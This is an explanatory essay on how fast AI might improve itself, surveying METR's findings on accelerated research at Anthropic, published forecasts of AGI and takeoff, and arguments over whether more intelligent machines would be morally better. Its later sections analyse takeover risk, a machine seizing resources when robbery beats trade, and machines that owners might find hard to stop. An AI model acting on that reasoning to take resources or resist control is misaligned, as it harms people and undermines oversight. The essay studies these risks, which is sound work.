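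Naam also argues that better AI may be needed to maintain the present pace. If AI tools triple a laboratory's research effort while the next improvement becomes three times as hard to find, progress continues at the same rate. Engineers would correctly report that AI had transformed their work, yet benchmark scores would keep rising at the same pace as before. This is a good explanation of how productivity can rise sharply while progress stays steady.

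Naam's argument is less convincing as a description of Anthropic in late 2026. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration, but he published his essay in September, before METR's analysis of the unreleased models. If METR is right, AI has recently done more than offset the growing difficulty of the research. Naam could still be right about the strength of the feedback, because AI could raise the pace of research to a new level without making it rise any further.

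### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving only his own views, responded to METR's report in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He distinguishes two ways a technology can improve itself. In weak recursion, it is an important input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for building more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball thinks this has never happened. Even humans, who build on what earlier generations learned, do not design better brains for their children.

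Ball considers METR's report good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. He notes that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that human researchers usually specify those tasks, following objectives that managers have set.

He also questions how conclusive the result about compute is, because METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Anthropic uses other compute to run the models that write its software, design experiments and analyse results, and AI companies have expanded this enormously since METR's baseline period. On this view, AI is speeding up the research partly because Anthropic is spending far more money on running it. That is consistent with METR's guess that most of the acceleration comes from AI, but it means the acceleration could slow if spending stopped growing.

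These terms resemble Yampolskiy's weak and strong self-improvement, but Ball's distinction depends on whether a system can do all the work of improving itself without people, rather than on whether it gets better at improving itself. Ball would call it weak recursion if a laboratory used each model to build the next one faster, even if the process were accelerating.

This limits what we can infer about takeoff speed from the distinction. Weak recursion could be very fast if a few people could direct a huge amount of artificial research without slowing it down. Ball says weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anything seen so far. Strong recursion could be slow if each successor needed a new generation of chips. The distinction is more useful for thinking about control, because people who still choose the goals and approve the results have a chance to stop.

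### What one doubling means for a hard takeoff

A pace that doubles once is very different from a pace that keeps doubling, but the two look the same at first. The table gives the total progress under each, measured in years of progress at the old pace:

| Years elapsed | Pace doubles once | Pace doubles every year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 8 | 30 |

METR's estimate covers about one year, so it cannot show whether the pace of progress has doubled only once or will keep accelerating. If superintelligence were ten years beyond the human level at the earlier pace, a single doubling would cut that to five years, which would be a soft takeoff. But nobody knows the distance. If it were only one year, as it might be if Good was right that the range of human ability is narrow, the doubled pace would cover it in six months, which would be a hard takeoff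 even without further acceleration.

When a laboratory's yearly gain on a capability index doubles, the equivalent increase in training compute can more than double. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that seven points on Epoch's index are equivalent to tripling training compute. By that estimate, a gain of 14 points a year is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute, and a gain of 28 points a year is equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

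Anthropic finished three training runs for unreleased models between July and October. This does not show that the generation time has fallen to a month or two, because Anthropic may have developed the models in parallel instead of using each one to build the next. METR's public findings do not include how much Model 2 helped to build Model 4.

METR thinks there is a significant risk of further acceleration. It found no sign that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in its current view. To show that AI was driving a continuing acceleration, evaluators would have to see the pace of progress rise again as models took over more of the research, without a matching rise in spending and staff. They would also have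 to measure the pace more than once a year, since a hard takeoff could begin and end between two annual reports.

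## What timelines have been proposed, and how have they fared?

Some forecasts date the start of a takeoff, and others estimate its length. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, did both in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and put the Singularity in 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in one year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. That sixteen-year rise would be a soft takeoff. In 1965, Good gave only a starting date. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

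### When would a takeoff start?

Later forecasters have surveyed large groups or extended measured trends. In 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting political events. It published new results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The website Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. The institute and Metaculus both use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most of what people can do.

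In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, Scott Alexander and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent within a year. In March 2025, Anthropic told the United States government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027 (quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028 (Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*).

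| Forecaster | Made | Event predicted | Date given | Outcome by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI, then the Singularity | 2029 and 2045 | Open |
| Hall | 2007 | Superhuman AI without a conscience | Probably by about 2027 | Has not happened |
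| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 (median) | Open |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 (median) | Open |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Closest in mathematics |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Automated coding, then superintelligence | Both in 2027 | Somewhat behind schedule on most measures |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that can build its successor alone | By the end of 2028 | Open |
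| Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Open |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, then general AI | 2028 and 2032 | Open |

Hall's forecast of superhuman machines by 2027 looks doubtful because he also allowed a decade for the takeoff. The first general, self-improving AIs should therefore have appeared by about 2017, and they did not. Both forecasts can be right only if he would call a machine superhuman when it was slightly better than people.

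### Why do the dates differ so much?

Much of the spread comes from definitions. Sarma and colleagues note that the AI Impacts survey gives dates 69 years apart for machines doing every task and for the full automation of labour. They say full automation also requires businesses to use the machines, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider only whether machines could do each job, not whether anybody would adopt them. Since jobs consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Much of the gap therefore looks like an effect of wording, which is a reason to distrust both dates. The median date for every task also moved 13 years earlier between two surveys only a year apart.

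The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one could delay AGI for years. A system could start a takeoff long before meeting that definition, because it would only need to be good at AI research. Mowshowitz adds that some people use "timelines" to mean the date when AI takes over AI research, while others mean the point at which people can no longer change the outcome, or the date when everybody is dead.

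Forecasters also report different points in their probability distributions, such as the most likely year or the median. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028, and 10 per cent each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030. The timeline in *AI 2027* was close to the most likely year for several of the people who wrote it and earlier than their medians, but many readers took it for a central estimate.

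Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement.

### Were the recent forecasts too fast or too slow?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, checked how forecasts had done over the previous 18 months. AI experts had underestimated progress, and superforecasters and the public had underestimated it even more. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that people would have forecast well by expecting whatever the leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

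The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, though mathematicians have not formally validated the result. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. He is not a neutral judge, because he has argued since early 2025 that AGI by 2030 is a real possibility, but he scored his own misses as well as other people's.

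These results are a good reason to expect AI to keep beating cautious forecasts of benchmark scores. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because benchmarks consist of well-defined problems. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its own writers to grade them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would instead happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

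The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The forecasters themselves estimated that "uplift", or how much AI speeds up research, was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. The objection is serious because uplift would drive a takeoff. By November the forecasters thought uplift was ahead of the scenario. Either AI became much more useful to researchers within a few months, or at least one of the measurements was badly wrong.

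### How long would a takeoff last?

Estimates of the duration are hard to compare, because people start and stop the clock at different points.

| Forecaster | From | To | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | An AI that can keep improving itself | A mind far smarter than anything else | Weeks or hours |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence | About nine months |
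| Hall (2007) | First general, self-improving AIs | Machines significantly more capable than people | Ten years |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Human-level AI | The Singularity | Sixteen years |

In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a process that feeds its results back into itself should either fizzle out or explode. A gradual rise would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought would be a remarkable coincidence. But the growth equation does not support such a sharp division, because progress can look gradual for a long time when the feedback only slightly outweighs the diminishing returns. A takeoff lasting hours would also require producing each new generation of the system far faster than current methods of training large models allow.

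*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, far better than any human at AI research in November, and superintelligent in general in December. The gaps between steps shrink because each system speeds up work on the next. Nine months from the first step to the last is at the slow end of what people call a hard takeoff, but it would still leave a government little time to pass a law.

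In their 2025 paper, Davidson and Houlden estimated how much AI progress could fit into a year, rather than how long it would take to reach superintelligence. They assumed that AI had already automated AI research, and counted only improvements to software. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that more than three years of progress at recent rates would happen in less than one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years of progress would. Whether either case would be a hard takeoff depends on how far superintelligence is above the human level. If the gap were five years of progress at recent rates, three years of progress would not be enough to close it, but ten would.

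*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) takes the faster cases seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, contributed to it, as did Clark, Davidson, Eth, Clune and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that in one of the paper's scenarios a year's worth of advances takes weeks. If that meant five weeks, progress would be about ten times as fast as now, and a year at that pace would match Davidson and Houlden's less likely case.

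Chan and colleagues base their argument on an estimate that, once AI systems are as good as expert researchers, one developer could run an artificial workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. They don't claim that an explosion is certain, since shortages of compute, diminishing returns, slow training runs or tasks that are hard to automate could each prevent it. They want governments to be able to see how far companies have automated their research, and to have ways of pausing it, because there might be no time to set these up once an explosion had begun. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported in September 2026 that the paper also mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

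Many people from rival companies and universities signed the paper, which shows that the idea has spread beyond a small group of enthusiasts. Their signatures are not independent evidence about speed, because several signers had developed the models and arguments the paper draws on.

### What moved the AI Futures Project in November 2026?

The AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. News reports in January 2026 treated this as a retreat. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, relaying a *Guardian* article, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.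 The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, depending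 on the forecaster.

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, was the biggest single influence. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

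| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
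| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | During 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The last method starts with the many possible histories that the full model produces, each with different assumptions about things such as how much compute limits research. The forecasters kept only the histories in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and looked at when those reached a superhuman AI researcher. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because growth was slower in many of the remaining histories.

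This makes the forecast very sensitive to METR's number. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were only 1.3 times the old one. If AI accounted for four-fifths of that smaller increase, AI alone would multiply the pace by about 1.2. The speed-up in November would then be no larger than the one assumed for May, and most of the reason for the revision would disappear. The forecasters had thought a figure as high as 1.7 very unlikely, and METR's evidence is noisy, so a reader who trusts both should probably choose a figure in between.

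Agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use data from Anthropic and would all be wrong if its figures were misleading. The dates could also be earlier than estimated, because most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

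Extrapolating research taste in a straight line assumes that AI will keep getting better at choosing experiments as quickly as it has recently, and that skill is harder to check than whether a program runs. The estimate from automated tasks assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extended the same Anthropic data and got a similar result, with Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and possibly automating nearly all of it by the end of that year. If the few remaining tasks turned out to be the hardest, a company could automate 90 per cent quickly and then wait years for the rest.

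### Christiano's warning

Christiano, who proposed the definition of a slow takeoff based on economic growth, also changed his mind. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*), he gave extremely powerful AI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40 per cent chance by 2040. In November 2026 he told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed development (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026).

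In a lecture, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months (Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By takeover he meant AI overpowering human institutions, which is a different event from a takeoff. He added that no quantitative model or set of similar past events could supply such a probability, and that any number was somebody's subjective opinion. He serves on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself.

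Two recent developments had shifted Christiano's view: METR's report and how well AI systems were doing research in mathematics and computer science. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than it had advanced in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning did the same. He conceded that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but pointed out that companies are investing far more in automating it.

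The comparison with mathematics shows that AI can go from assisting a research field to transforming it within months. But it probably makes the same jump in machine learning look easier than it would be. Mathematicians can often check a proof without running an experiment, and computers can check some proofs automatically, but many machine learning ideas need a training run to test them.

### Objections to the new dates

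OpenAI published figures on its own research the same month. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that on a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in the pace of its models' progress, even though some employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. The article describes this data as richer than what METR could publish about Anthropic. Anthropic may have accelerated more because it was catching up. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this explains much of its acceleration. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs account for much of it. Their analysis does not establish how much was due to AI.

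Naam's main objection is that forecasters have used benchmarks to estimate how well AI does research work, which companies can now observe directly. He calculates that, on real research work, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The time horizons projected from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR and the AI Futures Project had expected a gap, but only of about tenfold at most.

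A constant gap would delay the forecasts without overturning them. If time horizons double every four months, closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, or 20 months, so a date of late 2027 would become the middle of 2029. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is more damaging. He reports that between June and October the time horizon on OpenAI's own tasks grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. That is only a few months of data from one company, and researchers may give AI harder or vaguer tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the data concern the work that matters most for a takeoff, and the November forecasts would be stronger if they accounted for it.

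Mowshowitz accepts much of the case for alarm but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He thinks some people are overreacting to a report whose conclusion they should have expected. He also thinks plans should work whether or not the takeoff comes that soon. If nobody slowed AI down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

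More data may not settle whether AI progress will accelerate or plateau. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works, so both can often fit new evidence into their view. Someone who thinks compute is the bottleneck can read a year of rapid progress as the last of the easy gains, while someone who thinks labour is the bottleneck will see it as the start of an intelligence explosion.

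The AI Futures Project's date also depends on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is a prediction about politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters who predicted AI's capabilities well, often just by extending trends on a graph, have a much worse record on politics and culture. The AI Futures Project is itself calling for a pause. If companies or governments agreed to one, a superhuman AI researcher would probably not arrive in 2027, and the missed date would not show whether the extrapolation had been right.

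## Why might a more intelligent machine be morally better?

A hard takeoff would be far less frightening if the machines it produced were morally better than people as well as more intelligent. Hall thought they could be, because he saw morality as mostly knowledge about how to live together, which more intelligent machines should be better at acquiring. Several philosophers have argued instead that reasoning itself leads towards morality. Hall's argument does not assume that deep moral truths exist, but it works best for machines that depend on others' cooperation. The philosophers' arguments could also apply to a machine that needed nobody, though they rely on more controversial claims about what reasoning can do.

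### Ethics as accumulated knowledge

Hall wrote that forty thousand years ago, people lived in tribes of a few hundred that were almost constantly at war. Human genes have hardly changed since then, yet people now live more or less at peace in societies that span continents. He concluded that people have become morally better mostly by becoming smarter, meaning that societies had accumulated better ideas while individual brains stayed much the same. He called ethics and science the same thing "in a surprisingly strong sense", because both allow people to use what earlier generations learned.

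Hall thought that much of this knowledge was about why honesty is beneficial. He cited a 2006 World Bank estimate that average wealth in rich countries was $439,063 per person. About 80 per cent of this was intangible, and Hall reported that roughly half of the intangible part was education and skills and the rest was the value of institutions. He argued that lying and stealing are profitable only in the very short term, and that smarter people are more likely to understand this. The figures are good evidence that a society gains from honest institutions, but weaker evidence that intelligence makes anyone honest, because a clever cheat can also profit from living among honest people.

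An earlier essay, *Ethics for Machines* (Hall, 2000), described a moral code as a set of rules that spread because societies prospered when their members obeyed them, even against their own interests and common sense. Nobody had to understand why the rules worked, so a code could guide people better than their own reasoning did. Hall warned that when people start changing their codes, they first change them to suit themselves. If so, greater intelligence could instead make an agent morally worse, because the agent would be better at finding excuses.

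Hall argued that people need moral rules because they cannot see far enough ahead. In a talk also titled *Ethics for Machines*, he gave the example of early chess programs that would take a pawn with the queen because their search stopped one move before the queen's capture. A program that searches further does not need a rule against the mistake. Hall expected machines with more experience to foresee the consequences that moral rules protect people from. This is plausible for harms that eventually come back to whoever causes them, but the argument does not cover harms that never do, such as cheating a dying man who has no friends.

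Peter Voss, in the Foresight Institute's *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, objected that Hall had confused description with prescription. Hall had explained that some moral codes spread because they made societies more numerous, enviable and powerful. But a society can also become powerful by enslaving its neighbours, so success alone does not make a code good. Machines could likewise be scrupulously honest with each other while treating people as livestock. Hall's argument therefore also depends on cooperation tending to spread to everyone, and he did think that groups gain trade and security by merging their codes.

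### Why reciprocity prospers

Hall's main evidence that selfish agents can learn to cooperate came from Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist who described his experiments in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. In each round, two programs choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. A program scores as follows:

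| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It cooperates | 3 points | 0 points |
| It defects | 5 points | 1 point |

Defecting earns a program more in that round, whatever the other program does. But if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would have got if both had cooperated.

Fourteen programs entered the first tournament, in which each match lasted 200 rounds. The winner was tit for tat, a very short program that cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other program did last. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries. The entrants knew which program to beat, but tit for tat won again. Axelrod credited its success to four qualities: it was never the first to defect, it retaliated at once, it forgave as soon as the other program cooperated again, and it was easy to understand.

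Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a single match. It loses by 199 points to 204 against a program that always defects. It does well overall because two tit-for-tat players earn 600 points each from their match, while two constant defectors earn only 200 each. Suppose that ten programs all play each other:

| Tit-for-tat players among the ten | Score of each tit-for-tat player | Score of each constant defector |
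| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,791 | 1,804 |
| 2 | 2,192 | 1,808 |
| 5 | 3,395 | 1,820 |

One tit-for-tat player does slightly worse than the defectors around it, but two already do better. If agents copy whatever succeeds, reciprocity will spread.

The result depends on the players expecting to meet again. With these scores, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns more points than always defecting only if the chance of another round is above one half. Hall thought this would give machines an advantage, because they might live indefinitely. They would have more to gain from a lasting relationship and more to lose from being discovered, since "forever is a long time to try to hide an illicit deed". They could also keep track of far more partners than a person can, and avoid the cheats.

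Hall (2000) expected that machines without consciences would eventually evolve them, but only after many societies of machines had died out from fighting each other. He thought a machine as smart as a person would follow this reasoning and be glad to have a conscience from the start. But this shows only that a society of machines does better if its members have consciences. An individual machine might do better still if it were the only one without a conscience, unless the others could find out that it lacked one.

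The scores also apply only if each player can hurt the other by retaliating. If a very powerful machine got 4 points when both sides defected, because the weaker player could hardly harm it, it would earn more by defecting in every round, however long the game lasted. Hall acknowledged this problem under the heading "The Bad News", writing that AIs might differ in ability much more than people do, especially if some got an early lead in acquiring resources, and that this could remove the evolutionary pressure to reciprocate. His argument is therefore strongest for the gradual takeoff he expected, with many machines of similar ability, and weakest for the hard takeoff that people were worried about.

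### What machines could do without

Hall also thought that machines could avoid some human faults. He wrote that babies are born to lie, cheat and steal because they evolved to survive in the worst society they might grow up in. Engineers could instead build machines that start out nice and learn selfishness only if they need it. Machines would have no use for sexual jealousy or for the instinct for rank, which Hall thought had once helped groups survive famine by making the weak give way to the strong. He blamed the instinct for rank for the results of Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which ordinary people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because a scientist told them to. A machine without that instinct would be harder for a tyrant to misuse, but it might also be harder for its owners to stop.

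A machine could also be more trustworthy if others could inspect it. Hall illustrated this with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor offers you a glass box containing a thousand dollars and a closed box. The predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expects you to leave the glass box behind. The money is already in place when you choose, so you seem to lose nothing by taking both boxes. But only people who can be relied on to leave the thousand dollars will find the million. Business partners face a similar problem, because each wants to deal with someone who will not cheat given the chance.

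People make their threats and promises believable partly through emotions. For example, a threat of revenge is more believable from someone angry enough to carry it out whatever the consequences. Hall suggested that machines could instead open their programs to inspection and so prove that they would keep their promises. This would be a moral advantage over people, who often deceive themselves about their motives. But nobody can read a language model's weights the way a programmer reads code, so a company could publish every weight without knowing whether the model would keep its promises.

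A new machine could start with the experience of many earlier ones. If morality summarises lessons that people learned through hard experience, the machine would have more direct access to those lessons. It could also read everything ever written on ethics and game theory.

Builders could give a machine all these advantages, but Hall did not expect every builder to do so. He predicted that corporate AIs would probably be aggressive and selfish, and that armies would not want machines that questioned orders on moral grounds. Today's models also learn from human writing, which is full of jealousy and status-seeking, so a machine can pick up habits from people without sharing their evolutionary past.

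### Trade with a much more capable partner

Hall used the economic law of comparative advantage to argue that machines would gain from trading with people even if the machines were better at everything. In his example, you can make 8 widgets or 4 doohickeys in an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes 8 doohickeys, and you give him 12 widgets for all 8 doohickeys.

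| | Goods after the trade | Time needed to make them alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You | 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys | 8.5 hours |
| Joe | 12 widgets | 12 hours |

You have saved half an hour and Joe has saved four hours. You give up two widgets to make one doohickey, while Joe gives up only one. You both gain at any price between one and two widgets per doohickey, so Joe has something worth selling even though he is worse at both jobs.

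The example does not guarantee Joe a living. You would never pay more than two widgets for a doohickey, so he can earn at most 16 widgets a day. If food and rent cost him 20 widgets a day, he will starve even though each trade benefits you both. Your own gain could also become too small to be worth the trouble. If you became a thousand times as productive at both jobs, the range of possible prices would stay the same, but trading with Joe would save you only 1.8 seconds a day. If checking his work took you two seconds, you would be better off without him.

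The law also doesn't show that trading with Joe is better than robbing him. Suppose you are a machine that can copy itself using few resources, and a copy needs only Joe's workshop to start work. If you took the workshop, you and your copy could make 112 widgets and 8 doohickeys a day, instead of the 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys you would have after trading. You would be better off taking it unless you lost more than 60 widgets a day through punishment or lost trust. Hall's bad news includes a general version of this problem. If two agents with different goals could use the same resource, each will do better by its own standards if it controls the resource.

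Comparative advantage therefore gives machines a reason to trade with people they cannot or do not want to rob. Something else, such as a conscience or a law that the machines obey, has to protect Joe's workshop.

### Moral truths that motivate

Hall's machines would behave well largely because it paid them to. A different argument concerns what a machine would do if it knew the truth about morality, whether or not acting on it paid. The argument has three premises:

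1. Moral realism: there are moral truths, and they do not depend on what anybody believes or wants.
2. Discoverability: a sufficiently intelligent reasoner would discover these truths, including some that people have missed.
3. Internalism: anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right is motivated, at least to some extent, to do it.

If all three are true, a sufficiently intelligent machine would know more than people do about what is right and would be motivated to do it. Whether it acted rightly would still depend on how strong that motivation was. A person can sincerely believe they ought to visit a sick friend, feel some desire to go, and still stay home.

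Philosophers disagree about every premise. Anti-realists hold that there are no objective moral truths, as the interviewer explains in Joseph Noel Walker's *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*. Even if such truths exist, a machine might not be able to discover them by reasoning alone. For instance, it might need to have felt pain to understand why pain is bad.

The most doubtful premise in this argument is internalism, the view that anyone who judges an act wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. An obvious counterexample is a swindler who knows that fraud is wrong and doesn't care. Internalists usually reply that he doesn't really judge fraud to be wrong and knows only that other people call it wrong. That reply may save internalism, but it weakens the case for moral machines, because a machine could then predict perfectly what people would call wrong without making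 any moral judgment of its own.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent wants for its own sake. According to Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, opponents of the thesis have to claim that moral reasoning and knowledge limit which final goals a system can have. Dung cites Müller and Cannon, who argue that even humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable and morally defensible. A superintelligence could presumably ask the same question, though it is less clear that the answer would change what it wanted.

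### Singer's escalator of reason

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer has described how reasoning might change what people want. In *The expanding circle* (Singer, 1981), he argued that altruism began as an inherited drive to protect relatives and neighbours, and that reasoning turned it into a chosen ethic that covers more and more beings. In a passage quoted on Quotewise, he compared beginning to reason with stepping onto an escalator that rises out of sight, because we do not choose how far we will travel after the first step.

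The first step in Singer's argument is that people have to justify themselves to others. If I take your food, I can't persuade you that it was fair just by saying that I am me. Singer made this point in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll on Preposterous Universe. He credited the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick with the idea that people can look at things from "the point of view of the universe", from which my interests are no more important than yours. Singer concludes that a consistent reasoner should give equal weight to the interests of everyone affected.

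The argument that a more intelligent machine would be morally better depends on the premise that rationality requires impartiality. An egoist can consistently reject this premise by saying that everyone should pursue their own interests, since that rule treats everyone alike. A machine so powerful that it never needs to justify itself might also never begin the reasoning that leads to impartiality.

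People do not always act on such reasoning even when they accept it. A discussion of Singer's work in The New York Review of Books considers a principle that would explain why anyone who sees a child drowning has to help. The principle also seems to imply that people should give away far more money to save children in distant countries. Most people agree about the drowning child but resist giving away so much. One possible explanation is that they resist only out of self-interest. If so, understanding a moral truth does not reliably produce moral conduct, but a machine might act more morally than people because it might have less self-interest to overcome.

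The historical evidence for an escalator is disputed too. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern suggests that what looks like moral progress may be a series of shifts in which some groups gain consideration and others lose it. If he is right, people could reason more than they used to without moving steadily towards equal concern for all.

### Petersen's argument from learned goals

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) argues that a superintelligence could become ethical without starting from an ethical goal. He uses Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, and which therefore turns everything into paperclips, including people. Petersen points out that this goal is vague. It leaves open whether staples count, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or one that can never hold paper because the machine has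 used up all the paper. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

Petersen proposes that a machine could learn a final goal by looking for coherence, or a good fit among all its goals and beliefs. This is his answer to a problem he calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, that reason seems to have been its real goal all along, and if it has no reason, the change is arbitrary. But a machine that finds its goals both favor and forbid tiny paperclips has to resolve the conflict, and it needs no deeper goal to see that something is wrong.

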